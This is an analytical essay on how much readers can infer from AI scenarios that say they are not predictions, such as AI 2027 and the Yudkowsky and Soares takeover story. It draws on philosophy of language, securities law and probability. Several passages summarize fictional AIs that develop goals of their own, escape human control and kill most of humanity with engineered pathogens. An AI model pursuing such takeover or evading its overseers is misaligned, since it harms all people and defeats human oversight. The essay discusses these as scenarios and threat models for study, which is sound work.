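# AI scenarios that say they are not predictions: what readers may infer from them

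## What disclaimed AI scenarios are and what their disclaimers say

A disclaimed scenario is a detailed account of a possible future, published with a statement limiting how far readers should treat it as a forecast. Such scenarios have become common in writing about artificial intelligence. Researchers who worry about AI, and lately investment analysts and government offices, describe the coming years with dates, companies, treaties and unemployment figures. Near the top, they say that this is a scenario and not a prediction, or that it is one possible future among many.

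Some of these scenarios end with AI having wrecked the economy or killed nearly everyone. How much a reader can infer from them about the actual future depends on what the disclaimer is meant to cover. If it covers the whole story, the reader has perhaps learned only what some well-informed people can imagine. If it covers only the dates and names, the reader has learned what those people expect, and may have good reason to revise their own expectations. The wording of these disclaimers varies far more than the stock phrase "not a prediction" suggests.

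### Terms

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines scenarios as "structured, evidence informed narratives that explore a range of plausible futures". A forecast, which scenario authors mostly call a "prediction", is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, and later events can count for or against it. A recommendation is a claim about what somebody ought to do. In a thought experiment, the author works out the consequences of a supposition without claiming that it will come true. One text can be several of these at once.

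A person's credence in a claim is how probable they take it to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A conjunction is a claim that several things all happen, and it can never be more probable than any one of them. A detailed story is a long conjunction. If a reader gives each step of a ten-step story a credence of 0.8, assuming the earlier steps have happened, their credence in the whole story should be about 0.11.

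Beliefs about when an event will happen are often summarized by a modal year or a median year. The modal year is the one someone thinks most likely for the event, and the median year is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. These can be years apart. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in each of 2029 and 2030, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years. Their modal year is 2027, even though they are 80% confident that the event will not happen that year. Their median year is 2030, when the running total passes 50%.

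### *AI 2027* and its several hedges

The best-known case is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced it. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

In the story, by early 2027 a fictional American company called OpenBrain has AI that is close to automating all its coding. China steals the leading model. The AIs take over AI research, and within about a year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AIs have goals of their own, someone leaks the evidence, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the AIs come to run both superpowers, and in 2030 they kill almost all humans with a bioweapon.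 In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and has only a few months to test it, but the design turns out to work.

In the foreword, the authors call the scenario their "best guess about what that might look like". They add that being concrete means "depicting one of many possible futures". A few lines later they say they are not recommending anything and write: "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Of the three quoted phrases, only the second weakens the claim to be a prediction, and only a little, since any forecast of something complicated depicts one of many possible futures.

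They do express uncertainty about the date. In November 2025 they added a note to the foreword saying that they did not know when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) would arrive. According to the note, 2027 was their modal year at the time of publication, and their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives those medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. They concede there that they had not reported the medians very prominently, but they also complain, with some justification, that some newspapers took them to be confident of 2027.

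Alexander described the story differently in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, where he suggested that readers think of it as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". Both this description and "most likely year" fit the made-up distribution above, in which 2027 is the most likely single year but four-fifths of the probability is on slower futures. I suspect few readers take the two descriptions to express the same belief.

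*AI 2027* also expresses less confidence in the later parts of its story. An aside at the end of 2026 calls the forecast up to that point "substantially more grounded than what follows", because until then it mostly extends straight lines on computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. The scenario describes its pace for 2027, from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that beats all humans at everything, as "roughly our median guess", and says progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page names April 2027, before the story's fork, takeover and deaths, as the last moment that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

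In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland said the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the high-level points (timing, whether the AIs turn against their makers, how far the government gets involved). It then had to fill in specifics that it knew to be unlikely. For example, the team made the AIs value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any aim, and Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

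Lifland also explained why "best guess" can't mean the most likely event at every step. Suppose some wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, although the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. The story will therefore have too few shocks. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably still has too few, but recognizes that any shock added would very likely be wrong and that critics would point to it.

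The second ending also serves as a disclaimer. Lifland gave several reasons for writing it, including a worry that a single ending would make the authors seem more confident than they were. The team had first tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but had trouble producing one that seemed realistic. That difficulty is evidence about what the authors believe, and readers could not have learned it from the foreword.

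### A recommendation with predictions inside it

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" and says it is not the group's best guess about the future. The launch post describes it as what the group thinks should happen, though plausible enough to aim for.

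The authors do not expect governments to carry out the plan, but they write in the same disclaimer that "the *subsequent effects depicted* are predictions". Most of the story is therefore a conditional forecast of what would happen if governments did carry it out. A reader may give the deal itself a credence of 0.05 and still hold the authors to the effects they predict would follow from it. However, if no government adopts anything like Plan A, nobody will find out whether those predictions were any good.

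Outside the story, the authors also make claims without that condition. They write that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within 1 to 10 years, and they do not expect humans to keep effective control if the race continues. Both are predictions, so the disclaimer "a recommendation, not a prediction" does not apply to the whole website.

### The path and the destination

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disclaim much more of their story but much less of its ending. In their 2025 book, they argue that nobody should build superintelligence, and the second part tells the story of an AI that takes over. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* in The Argument, the AI explores many routes to power and then releases a highly transmissible virus it designed.

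*Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the book's scenario "isn't a prediction". It explains that each choice in the plot may seem plausible alone, but after a few of them that exact path is very unlikely. It adds that often "the outcome is more predictable than the pathway", since very different routes can lead to the same ending.

This is consistent, because if a thousand different paths end in disaster and each has a probability of 0.0009, each path is very unlikely but disaster has a probability of 0.9. One story can't show that the other 999 paths also end in disaster, so that claim needs arguments from outside the story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, states the conclusion without a fictional frame in *The Problem* (2024), which says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything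 like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

*A Medium Scenario*, an online story about the near future, says to expect errors in its details and very probably in larger things as well. It also says AI is "nearly certain" to have large effects within 5 to 10 years, even if AI stops short of superintelligence.

### Scenarios without odds

The Citrini memo comes closest to a plain thought experiment. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published it with Alap Shah in February 2026, written as if in June 2028. By then, according to Fortune's (2026) summary, the S&P 500 has fallen 38%, unemployment is 10.2%, and AI has displaced white-collar workers on a large scale. OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces the preface: "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." Citrini and Shah write that their "sole intent" is to model a relatively neglected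 possibility, and they hope to leave readers better prepared for "left tail risks", which are improbable but very bad outcomes.

That withdraws the date, the figures and the outcome as predictions, and the preface gives no probability instead. "Left tail" suggests a low probability but doesn't specify it. Within days, a summary of Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a podcast episode about the memo, put the scenario's probability at 10 to 15%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the scenario had already helped to cause a market dip by then.

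Official bodies decline to give odds as part of their method. The Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and escapes proper control. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes, "They are not predictions," and the office considers estimating their likelihood outside the report's scope.

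The office's new scenarios follow the method of its original 2023 set. For that set, staff combined the extremes of five uncertain factors into 32 possible worlds and kept the 13 that were internally consistent. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. No one picked the most likely scenarios at any stage. The scenarios also leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them, and this omission alone would make them odd forecasts of Britain in 2030.

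Yet the same document makes firm claims. The first key finding is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase", and McLean says it is clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030. There is also a small inconsistency between the foreword, where the future "may" involve elements from all the scenarios, and the main text, where it "will" include elements from each.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has published a comparable set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) calls them "plausible but uncertain futures intended to inform policy discussions, not predictions" and assigns them no probabilities. In the four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They are broad and include few specific events, so the conjunction problem barely applies to them, and together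 they cover most of what could happen to AI capabilities. The paper does claim that the evidence, as of October 2025, could not rule out any of the four, so someone who had dismissed rapid acceleration as fantasy would have to disagree with it.

### What each text leaves standing

| Text | What its authors disclaim | What they still claim |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Certainty about the date; most details; a single outcome | 2027 as the likeliest year; a rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence; enormous impact within a decade |
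| *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project) | Any expectation that governments will adopt the plan, and so the date and the good outcome | The effects, if governments did adopt it; smarter-than-human AI probably within 1 to 10 years |
| Takeover story by Yudkowsky and Soares (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) | The details of the path | The outcome, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods |
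| Citrini memo (OODA Loop) | Date, details and outcome; the preface gives no likelihood | That the risk deserves more study and some preparation |
| UK scenarios (Government Office for Science) | Any estimate of likelihood; completeness | That each scenario is plausible; that capabilities will keep rising |
| OECD scenarios (Hobbs and colleagues) | Any estimate of likelihood | That the evidence excludes none of the four |

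*AI 2027* differs from the other scenarios here because its authors never wrote that it was not a prediction. In the foreword they speak of "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" so that people can judge years later who was right. They offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed their minds on an important forecast. They also invited bets from people who disagreed, which suggests that they stood by their forecasts.

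The team has continued to treat *AI 2027* as a prediction. *AI 2040* opens by saying that in the earlier scenario "we predicted" that the race would end in extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power, which combines the two endings into one prediction that one or the other would happen. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander credits the team with having predicted the rise of coding agents in early 2026. A reader who dismisses *AI 2027* as only a scenario is therefore discounting its claims more than the team has.

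## What a disclaimer takes back and what it leaves asserted

Writing "this is a scenario, not a prediction" is an act, like saying "I promise" or "only joking". It changes what the writer has committed to in the rest of the text. Philosophy of language can help us work out how much it changes, because it studies what speakers convey without saying it and what they vouch for when they say it outright.

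### Implicature and cancellation

Suppose Ann asks Ben whether a new restaurant is any good, and Ben replies that the bread was excellent. Ben hasn't criticized the food, but Ann will probably eat elsewhere because his answer suggests the rest wasn't very good. That suggestion is an implicature, something a speaker conveys without literally saying it. The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the term, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

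Grice's explanation starts from a Cooperative Principle, by which people in a conversation assume that the others are contributing what it needs. He spelled this out in four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange calls for and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). Ben's answer seems to give too little information. Ann still assumes that he is cooperating, so she looks for a reason why he mentioned only the bread, and finds one.

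Speakers can cancel an implicature p by adding "but not p" without contradicting themselves. Ben can add "and the rest was just as good", whereas he can't add "but the bread was bad". Grice treated this as a mark of implicature, and Bottyan's overview of the theory argues that it is the only one of Grice's six marks that works as a practical test.

Detailed AI scenarios carry this kind of implicature. When a former AI company employee names the month in which a model becomes able to do an engineer's job, readers infer that the writer expects this to happen around then. A vaguer date would have illustrated the danger equally well, so by the maxim of Quantity the extra detail should reflect what the writer expects. A writer who adds "this is not a prediction" cancels that inference. "The model arrives in March, though I don't expect it in March" makes sense in a scenario but not in a forecast.

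But a speaker who cancels one inference doesn't cancel the others. After Ben has praised the rest of the meal, Ann still infers that he thinks she might like to eat there. So readers need to work out which inferences "not a prediction" cancels.

### What an assertion vouches for

A scenario consists of ordinary declarative sentences, such as "unemployment passes 10%", and in most writing a sentence like that commits its author to its truth. The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed the rule that you should assert something only if you know it. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) gives some of the evidence. "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did" sounds absurd, although both halves could easily be true. "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds fine. "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" sounds odd, because someone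 who knew would have no reason to hedge. These patterns make sense if a plain assertion requires knowledge.

Not everyone accepts the rule. Rival accounts require belief, reasonable belief, or certainty. The choice makes little difference here, because on most of these accounts someone who asserts a thing outright becomes answerable for it. Benton and van Elswyk quote Williamson as saying that to assert is "to confer a responsibility (on oneself)" for the truth of what one says.

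A speaker who hedges conveys a weaker position than knowledge and is answerable only for that. Someone who says "I think Jane left" is still committed to thinking so and should have decent grounds. *Hedged testimony* (van Elswyk) adds that a hedge also changes which attitude the hearer is entitled to form. A reader who learns that 2027 is the authors' "best guess" has a reason to take 2027 seriously, but no reason to plan as if the date were settled.

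Words like "probably" are harder to classify, because they can either weaken a claim or be what the claim is about. Benton and van Elswyk show this with the sentence "Jane probably left the party". A speaker who was asked who *probably* left is making a full-strength assertion about a probability, while a speaker who was asked who left is making a weakened claim about Jane. The AI Futures Project's statement that companies will "probably" build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years can be read either way. If it is read as a claim about how likely this is, it needs reasons, and a critic can ask for them now.

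The disclaimer "not a prediction" differs from a hedge in both strength and position. According to van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse*, a plain declarative signals by default that the speaker knows what it states, and a hedge overrides that signal. A hedge like "I think" appears inside the sentence it weakens, while a disclaimer at the top of a scenario has to override the signal for several hundred sentences, most of which look like statements of fact.

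### Asserting, conjecturing, supposing and telling a fiction

An author who asserts "AI does most office work by 2029" vouches for its truth, while one who conjectures it vouches for having some grounds, and a critic can reply that those grounds are poor. Benton and van Elswyk group predicting and conjecturing with asserting, as acts that present the world as being a certain way. On one account they discuss, these acts differ in how well placed to judge the speaker claims to be.

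By contrast, an author who writes "suppose AI does most office work by 2029" makes no claim about what will happen by 2029, so "that won't happen" is no objection. The author does claim that the conclusions follow from the supposition. If they conclude that income tax receipts would collapse, a critic can fairly object that this doesn't follow.

In fiction the author pretends to assert. The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, describes storytellers as pretending to pass on historical information while their audience pretends to learn from it. The Citrini memo fits this description closely. It supposes mass layoffs and reports the consequences in the voice of people who have lived through them.

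An author who is pretending can still communicate sincerely. Lewis points out that an author and readers may share an understanding that the fiction will match what the author believes on general questions. Readers who know that the author is well informed can then learn about the world by working out what is true in the story. People who read AI scenarios for information rely on a similar understanding. They don't believe that a company called OpenBrain exists, but they suppose the authors think AI companies would behave roughly as it does. Disclaiming the names and dates leaves that understanding in place. As Lewis warns, relying on it can still mislead readers if the author is mistaken or wants to deceive them.

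### What survives "this is not a prediction"

A rough test for what an author still claims is to imagine the author telling the scenario and then denying the claim in question. If the denial is inconsistent with telling the scenario, the author can't disclaim the claim and still offer the text as a scenario. If the denial is only surprising, readers may assume the author makes the claim until the author denies it.

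The test shows that the disclaimer takes back certainty about the story, so readers can infer that the author isn't sure it will happen. "This is a scenario, not a prediction, and I'm certain it will happen" is as odd as saying that you believe Jane left and indeed know it. Readers can't infer that the author doubts the ending, since Yudkowsky and Soares disclaim their path to the outcome and still assert the outcome without contradiction.

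**Possibility.** An author who calls a scenario a plausible future still asserts that something like it could happen, even after saying it is not a prediction. A novelist who writes about dragons makes no such claim. The author can consistently say that this exact story will almost certainly not happen, but not that nothing of its kind could. The surviving claim is weak, because it is consistent with putting the chance of anything like the scenario at one in ten thousand, though a reader who had spent an hour on the text might feel cheated.

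Lewis suggested that a story can show that something is possible, not just claim it. He found it hard to tell whether a beggar could be dignified. If one could, he wrote, "a story could prove it", provided that the author worked it out more fully than philosophers usually work out their examples. Many people find it similarly hard to tell whether AI takeover is possible, because they can't see how software would get from a data centre to control of anything. A worked-out story can remove that difficulty without anyone assigning it a probability.

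The beggar example proves less than it may seem to, because the beggar only has to be conceivable, whereas an AI scenario has to be possible with existing factories, laws and power stations. A storyteller can leave out the obstacles. Lewis saw a related danger, that several things can each be true in a fiction even though they could not all be true together. For example, a scenario might make chips too scarce for anyone to catch up with the leader in one chapter and plentiful enough for a million robots in the next. Each chapter would be believable, so the reader would wrongly conclude that the whole scenario was possible.

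A scenario's causal steps survive the disclaimer as conditional claims. Suppose that in a scenario, layoffs cut consumer spending and the fall in spending causes more layoffs. By adding that this is not a prediction, the author takes back only the claim that the layoffs will happen. The author still claims that spending would fall if they did. An author who added, "Of course, if layoffs on this scale did happen, spending would hold up," would be rejecting the scenario itself.

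*AI 2040* explicitly calls the effects of its plan predictions, but its authors would be committed to them even if it didn't. The AI Futures Project says the story is for "stress-testing" its policy recommendations, and argues that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible scenario in which they succeed. Such a test is useful only if the people running it believe that the effects they write down would follow from the policy.

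Steps that the author chose from several candidates are an exception. The author is committed only to such a step being a reasonable continuation. Lifland, for example, thought the AIs' goals in *AI 2027* unlikely, and saying so doesn't contradict anything in the story. But readers often can't tell from the story which steps the author thinks would follow and which ones the author picked because the story needed a next step.

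By the maxim of Relation, publishing a scenario implicates that it deserves the reader's attention. An author could cancel that implicature without contradiction, for example by saying that the scenario was written for fun and that there is no reason to read it, but almost nobody wants to. Readers can't infer anything definite about probability from the implicature. A 1% chance of extinction deserves an hour of anyone's time, and so might a milder but more probable event that everyone else has overlooked. Citrini and Shah justify their memo in roughly the second way.

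### The charge of deniability

A disclaimer can also look like a way to avoid criticism. An author publishes a story of collapse with specific dates, gets the attention a prediction would get, and points to the disclaimer when somebody objects.

Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* describes how speakers in ordinary conversation, politics and law convey a message and then deny having meant it. The central case is insinuation, in which a speaker says something innocuous to convey something risky. Henry II supposedly asked whether anyone would rid him of a meddlesome priest. His knights killed Thomas Becket, and Henry denied that he had meant them to. Such denials can work even when everyone knows what the speaker meant, because hearers infer the message from unstated assumptions that are hard to prove.

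Camp rejects the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's view that speakers can never be held responsible for what they insinuate. In Camp's view, a denial works only if the words have another reasonable reading, on which the speaker was still making a minimally cooperative contribution. If every reasonable reading carries the objectionable message, the speaker is liable for it. The standard is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take the words, and the speaker's later account of their intentions doesn't override it.

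Under that standard, a writer who disclaims a story about 2028 can deny having forecast its events, because a reader could reasonably take the text as an exploration of how badly things might go. But the writer can't deny having presented such events as possible, because a disclaimer can't take back what all the reasonable readings have in common. The contradiction test gives the same result for much the same reason.

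Unlike Henry's question, disclaimed scenarios spell out their alarming content in full. They are closer to jokes, where the speaker disowns the words themselves. Camp borrows Al Franken's phrase "kidding on the square" for joking and also meaning it. An author who labels a story a mere scenario while privately expecting it to happen is doing something similar. Camp also notes that a hearer who spells out an insinuation invites the reply "You said it, not me". Critics of scenarios run the same risk. If they write that the authors "predict a crash in 2028", the authors can easily correct them, and the discussion moves from the crash to the misquotation.

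Nicholas Shackel's *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) compares certain doctrines to a motte-and-bailey castle, which has a pleasant but poorly defended area of land, the bailey, and a dank stone tower, the motte, where the inhabitants retreat under attack. Proponents of these doctrines make exciting claims, fall back on dull ones when criticized, and return to the exciting ones when the critics have gone. In an AI scenario, the bailey would be "AI will wreck the economy by 2028" and the motte would be "well, it could."

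Shackel was dismissive of the postmodernist philosophers he was writing about, and that tone shouldn't be carried over with his idea of the motte and bailey. The idea sets a fairly demanding standard of proof. Shackel speaks of "systematic vacillation", and a disclaimer by itself is only a motte. A critic also has to find the bailey, perhaps in an interview where the author drops the qualification, or in a habit of claiming credit for the events that came true and citing the disclaimer for those that didn't. The *AI 2027* team has claimed credit too, but it never disowned its forecasts.

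In a later post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel explained that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is not itself a fallacy, since a doctrine is a body of claims and a fallacy is a bad argument. He concludes that different people can hold the two parts, with some advancing the bailey under the cover of others who defend the motte. This could happen with AI scenarios, which enthusiasts can share without the preface. It seems unfair to blame an author who corrects those enthusiasts, but much fairer to blame one who reposts them. Shackel also names the crudest fallacy that such doctrines make possible, "Motte, therefore Bailey". A reader who infers "this will happen" from "this could happen" commits it, even if the author did nothing to encourage the inference.

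### The case for open supposition

People can reasonably suppose something in public without asserting it. Mathematicians suppose statements they believe are false in order to derive a contradiction. The AI Futures Project compares its work to the US military's detailed war games over Taiwan and to scenario planning by climate bodies and pandemic-preparedness offices. An officer who plays through an invasion hasn't forecast one, and it would be unreasonable to call the officer evasive for saying so.

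An author who supposes something for the sake of argument should state the supposition and not add others later without saying so. The conclusions should follow from it with the degree of confidence the author claims, and they remain conditional on it. If an author supposes mass unemployment, derives a banking crisis from it, and then calls for action because a banking crisis is coming, they have treated a conditional conclusion as a prediction.

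By these standards, readers can tell open supposition from evasion by looking at which objections the author answers with the disclaimer. "This isn't a prediction" answers the objection "That won't happen by 2028", but not "Your third step doesn't follow from your second". The one thing a person who supposes something must defend is that each step follows from the one before, so an author who answers the second objection with "it's only a scenario" is evading it.

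### Cautionary language in US securities law

American courts have had to decide when a warning excuses a statement about the future. Investors who lose money on shares or bonds may sue the company that sold them over its optimistic projections. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a court may dismiss such a suit if the company surrounded its projections with sufficient warnings. When the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit adopted the doctrine in 1993, it called the phrase shorthand for the established principle that a court must consider a statement in context (opinion reproduced by CounselStack).

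The case concerned bonds that paid for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In the prospectus, the partnership behind the casino said it believed it could repay the bondholders. According to the opinion's text on Justia, a blanket disclaimer that merely warns of risk will ordinarily be inadequate, and warnings must be "substantive and tailored to the specific future projections" that the investors challenge. The Taj Mahal prospectus met this standard by warning that nobody had run a casino of that size in Atlantic City, that competition there was intense, and that repayment was therefore uncertain. The investors also complained that it omitted the $1.3 million a day that the casino would have to win to cover its debts. The court thought this figure superfluous because the other warnings already made the danger clear.

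The court also relied on a 1991 Supreme Court decision about true statements that accompany misleading ones. Its opinion, available on Justia, quotes the justices as writing that "not every mixture with the true will neutralize the deceptive." A misleading statement remains misleading if only a financial analyst could spot the tension between it and the true one.

Congress wrote a similar rule into statute in 1995. Under the safe harbor in the U.S. Code, a company is not liable in a private suit for a forward-looking statement if it identified the statement as one and added "meaningful cautionary statements". These must identify important factors that could make the results differ materially from the projection. The committee that drafted the law wrote in a report, quoted on the legal site Mondaq, that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice."

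Vague warnings have failed this test. In *Slayton v. American Express*, the company had cautioned that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" could bring further losses. Posner, of the law firm Cooley, reports that the court found this too vague to be meaningful and held that it did not warn of the risk that materialized. A company whose warning fails may still escape liability. The law firm Paul Weiss (2010) explains that the court read the statute's conditions as alternatives, so an investor also has to prove that the company actually knew its statement was false or misleading. Read literally, the statute also protects a company that did know, as long as its warnings were good. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (Horwich, 2010) examines whether it does.

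The statute covers companies that file public reports and certain people who speak for them, so it does not directly apply to most people who write AI scenarios, but its standard for disclaimers is still instructive. "This is a scenario, not a prediction" is boilerplate, since a writer could attach it unchanged to any story about the future, and readers learn nothing from it about where this story is likely to go wrong. The aside in *AI 2027* that everything after 2026 is less well grounded is much closer to what the Third Circuit asked for, because readers learn from it which part to doubt and why.

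## How far a scenario should move a reader's probabilities

Readers who know which claims an author stands behind still have to decide how much to revise their own probabilities. They can use probability theory to check whether their revisions are consistent with each other, but not to settle what to believe about AI. After a vivid story, the right revision is often smaller than the one readers are inclined to make, and is sometimes zero.

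### The story and its ending

If each step in a ten-step story is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of only about 11%. That probability rises to 35% if each step is 90% likely, and falls to less than 3% if each is 70% likely. To give the whole story even odds, a reader has to be about 93% confident of every step.

The condition "given the steps before it" is easy to leave out. Suppose a reader judges each of the ten steps 80% likely without assuming the others. The probability of the whole story could then be anything from zero to 80%. It is 80% if either all the steps happen or none do, perhaps because they all depend on whether AI can do AI research. It is zero if there are five equally likely futures and each leaves out a different two of the ten steps. Steps in AI stories mostly support one another, since a company that has automated its coding is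 more likely to make fast progress the next year. A critic who multiplies ten separate guesses will therefore usually make the story look less likely than it is.

The probability of the ending is a different number, because the ending can also come about in other ways:

P(ending) = P(story) × P(ending if the story happens) + P(no story) × P(ending if it doesn't)

A story that ends in disaster might have a probability of 11%. If disaster also happens in 5% of the futures where the story doesn't come true, the total probability of disaster is about 15%. If it happens in 80% of those futures, the total is about 82%. The story's 11% is therefore only a minimum. As with the takeover story by Yudkowsky and Soares, the probability of disaster in the other futures has to be estimated from arguments outside the plot.

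One complaint about *AI 2027* is that many developments must each happen as *AI 2027* describes. If one comes late or turns out less impressive, everything after it becomes much less likely, so the timeline could be right only by luck. This is correct about the exact story, and its authors would hardly dispute it. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, accepts that the story is improbable but adds that it is still more likely than any other particular story.

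The ending of *AI 2027* may depend little on the steps before it, as Harms's own expectations show. He expects several American companies to stay close together, whereas *AI 2027* has a single leader. He doubts that China will have stolen the second-generation model by February 2027, thinks a blockade of Taiwan by August 2027 is fairly likely, and considers September too early for the model that turns against its makers. Yet his best guess also ends with humans losing control of the Earth, mostly in 2028. He thinks the theft hardly matters to the plot, because China might instead have begun nationalizing its AI companies, which would prompt much the same reaction from American officials.

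The complaint is stronger against steps that every route to the ending requires. Suppose that three of the ten steps are required: AI becomes able to do AI research, it acquires aims that its makers didn't intend, and nobody stops it in time. If each has an 80% probability given the ones before it, the probability of the ending is at most 51%, however many alternatives there are to the other seven steps. So a critic who doubts a step should ask whether the disaster could happen without it. Doubts about whether AI can speed up its own development weaken the scenario much more than doubts about the theft of a model. Harms treats that speed-up as the core of the danger and praises the scenario for emphasizing it.

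### The most likely year

If an author gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 57%. A reader who takes a story set in 2027 to mean that AGI will more likely than not arrive by the end of that year attributes to the author a probability above 50%, more than two and a half times the author's actual 20%.

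An author can reasonably use either year, since the modal year has the best chance of being exactly right and the median gives the smallest miss on average. But readers can infer very little about the rest of the author's beliefs from the modal year alone. A second author might give 2027 a 6% chance and each later year 5%, which also makes 2027 the modal year but puts the median at 2036. Both authors could honestly set a story in 2027, though they would disagree a great deal about how urgent the matter is.

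Gaps like this occur in real forecasts. Harms looked at AGI forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, two websites that pool many people's predictions. Both curves peaked in 2027 and had their midpoint in 2031.

Writing a story one step at a time tends to make its date too early. Harms says that the *AI 2027* team repeatedly imagined the most plausible next event, and that this leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. He thinks surprises don't cancel out, because a hardware breakthrough can't speed up progress as much as strict regulation or a collapse of civilization can slow it down.

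For example, suppose a project has five stages, and each has a 75% chance of taking three months and a 25% chance of taking a year. The most likely course of events is that every stage takes three months, which has a probability of about 24% and gives a total of 15 months. Any particular course with one year-long stage has a probability of only about 8%. But there are five such courses, one for each stage, so a total of 24 months has a probability of about 40%. A writer who picks the most likely event at every stage will therefore write the most likely story but have it end after 15 months, even though 24 months is the most likely total.

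A reader who wants a date should take it from an author's forecast, not from the plot. This doesn't make 2027 a bad choice for the scenario, since Kokotajlo and colleagues also produced a separate timelines forecast. Harms expects that something unlikely will slow things down and that people will look back on *AI 2027* and call it too fast. He wishes the authors had warned of this more visibly.

The date when superintelligence arrives can also affect how the scenario ends. Harms recalls Kokotajlo saying in a podcast interview that he would be much less pessimistic if it arrived after 2030. Suppose a reader thinks disaster is 70% likely if superintelligence arrives by the end of 2030 and 30% likely otherwise. If they put the chance of arrival by then at 57%, their probability of disaster is about 53%. If they decide that 57% is too high and cut it to 20%, their probability of disaster falls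 to 38%, a drop of less than a third, even though they cut the chance of early arrival by almost two thirds. A reader who finds the dates absurd may therefore still have most of the original reason to worry.

### Publication as evidence

Readers can also treat a scenario's existence as evidence. Its authors may know things that readers don't, and their decision to publish may reveal some of that knowledge. How much it reveals depends on what they would have done if their evidence had supported the opposite conclusion.

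Bayes' theorem gives the size of the update. A reader who gives an outcome a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the scenario's publication is if the outcome is coming than if it isn't. If the authors are twice as likely to publish when their evidence supports the outcome as when it doesn't, and the reader trusts that evidence completely, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If the authors would publish either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 10%, however good the story is.

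A decision not to publish is also evidence. Suppose "twice as likely" means a 60% chance of publishing when the evidence supports the outcome and a 30% chance when it doesn't. A reader who knows that the authors considered publishing and did not should lower a 10% probability to about 6%. The rises after publication and the falls after silence, weighted by how often each happens, average out to the original 10%. A reader who moves up after every alarming scenario and never moves down after a calm one, or after silence, will end up alarmed no matter what is true.

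The 18% figure is also too high, because nobody's evidence about the future is perfectly reliable. Suppose the authors' evidence would support the outcome 70% of the time if it were coming and 30% of the time if it weren't. With the same publishing habits, they would publish 51% of the time in the first case and 39% in the second. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3, and the reader should move from 10% to only about 13%.

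People who want to warn others are likely to publish alarming scenarios whether they think disaster is probable or not. Someone who gives human extinction a 5% chance has nearly as good a reason to write one as someone who gives it 70%, so the scenario is weak evidence of which probability its writer holds. It would be stronger evidence if the writer had been expected to publish something reassuring.

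Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they weren't trying to reach any particular outcome when they wrote the first ending of *AI 2027*, in which the AIs take over. The story could have ended well if they had believed something else, so the bad outcome is some evidence of what they found plausible. They then wrote a second ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, so it had to be hopeful whatever they believed. Harms considers only the first ending realistic and calls the second an exercise in hope.

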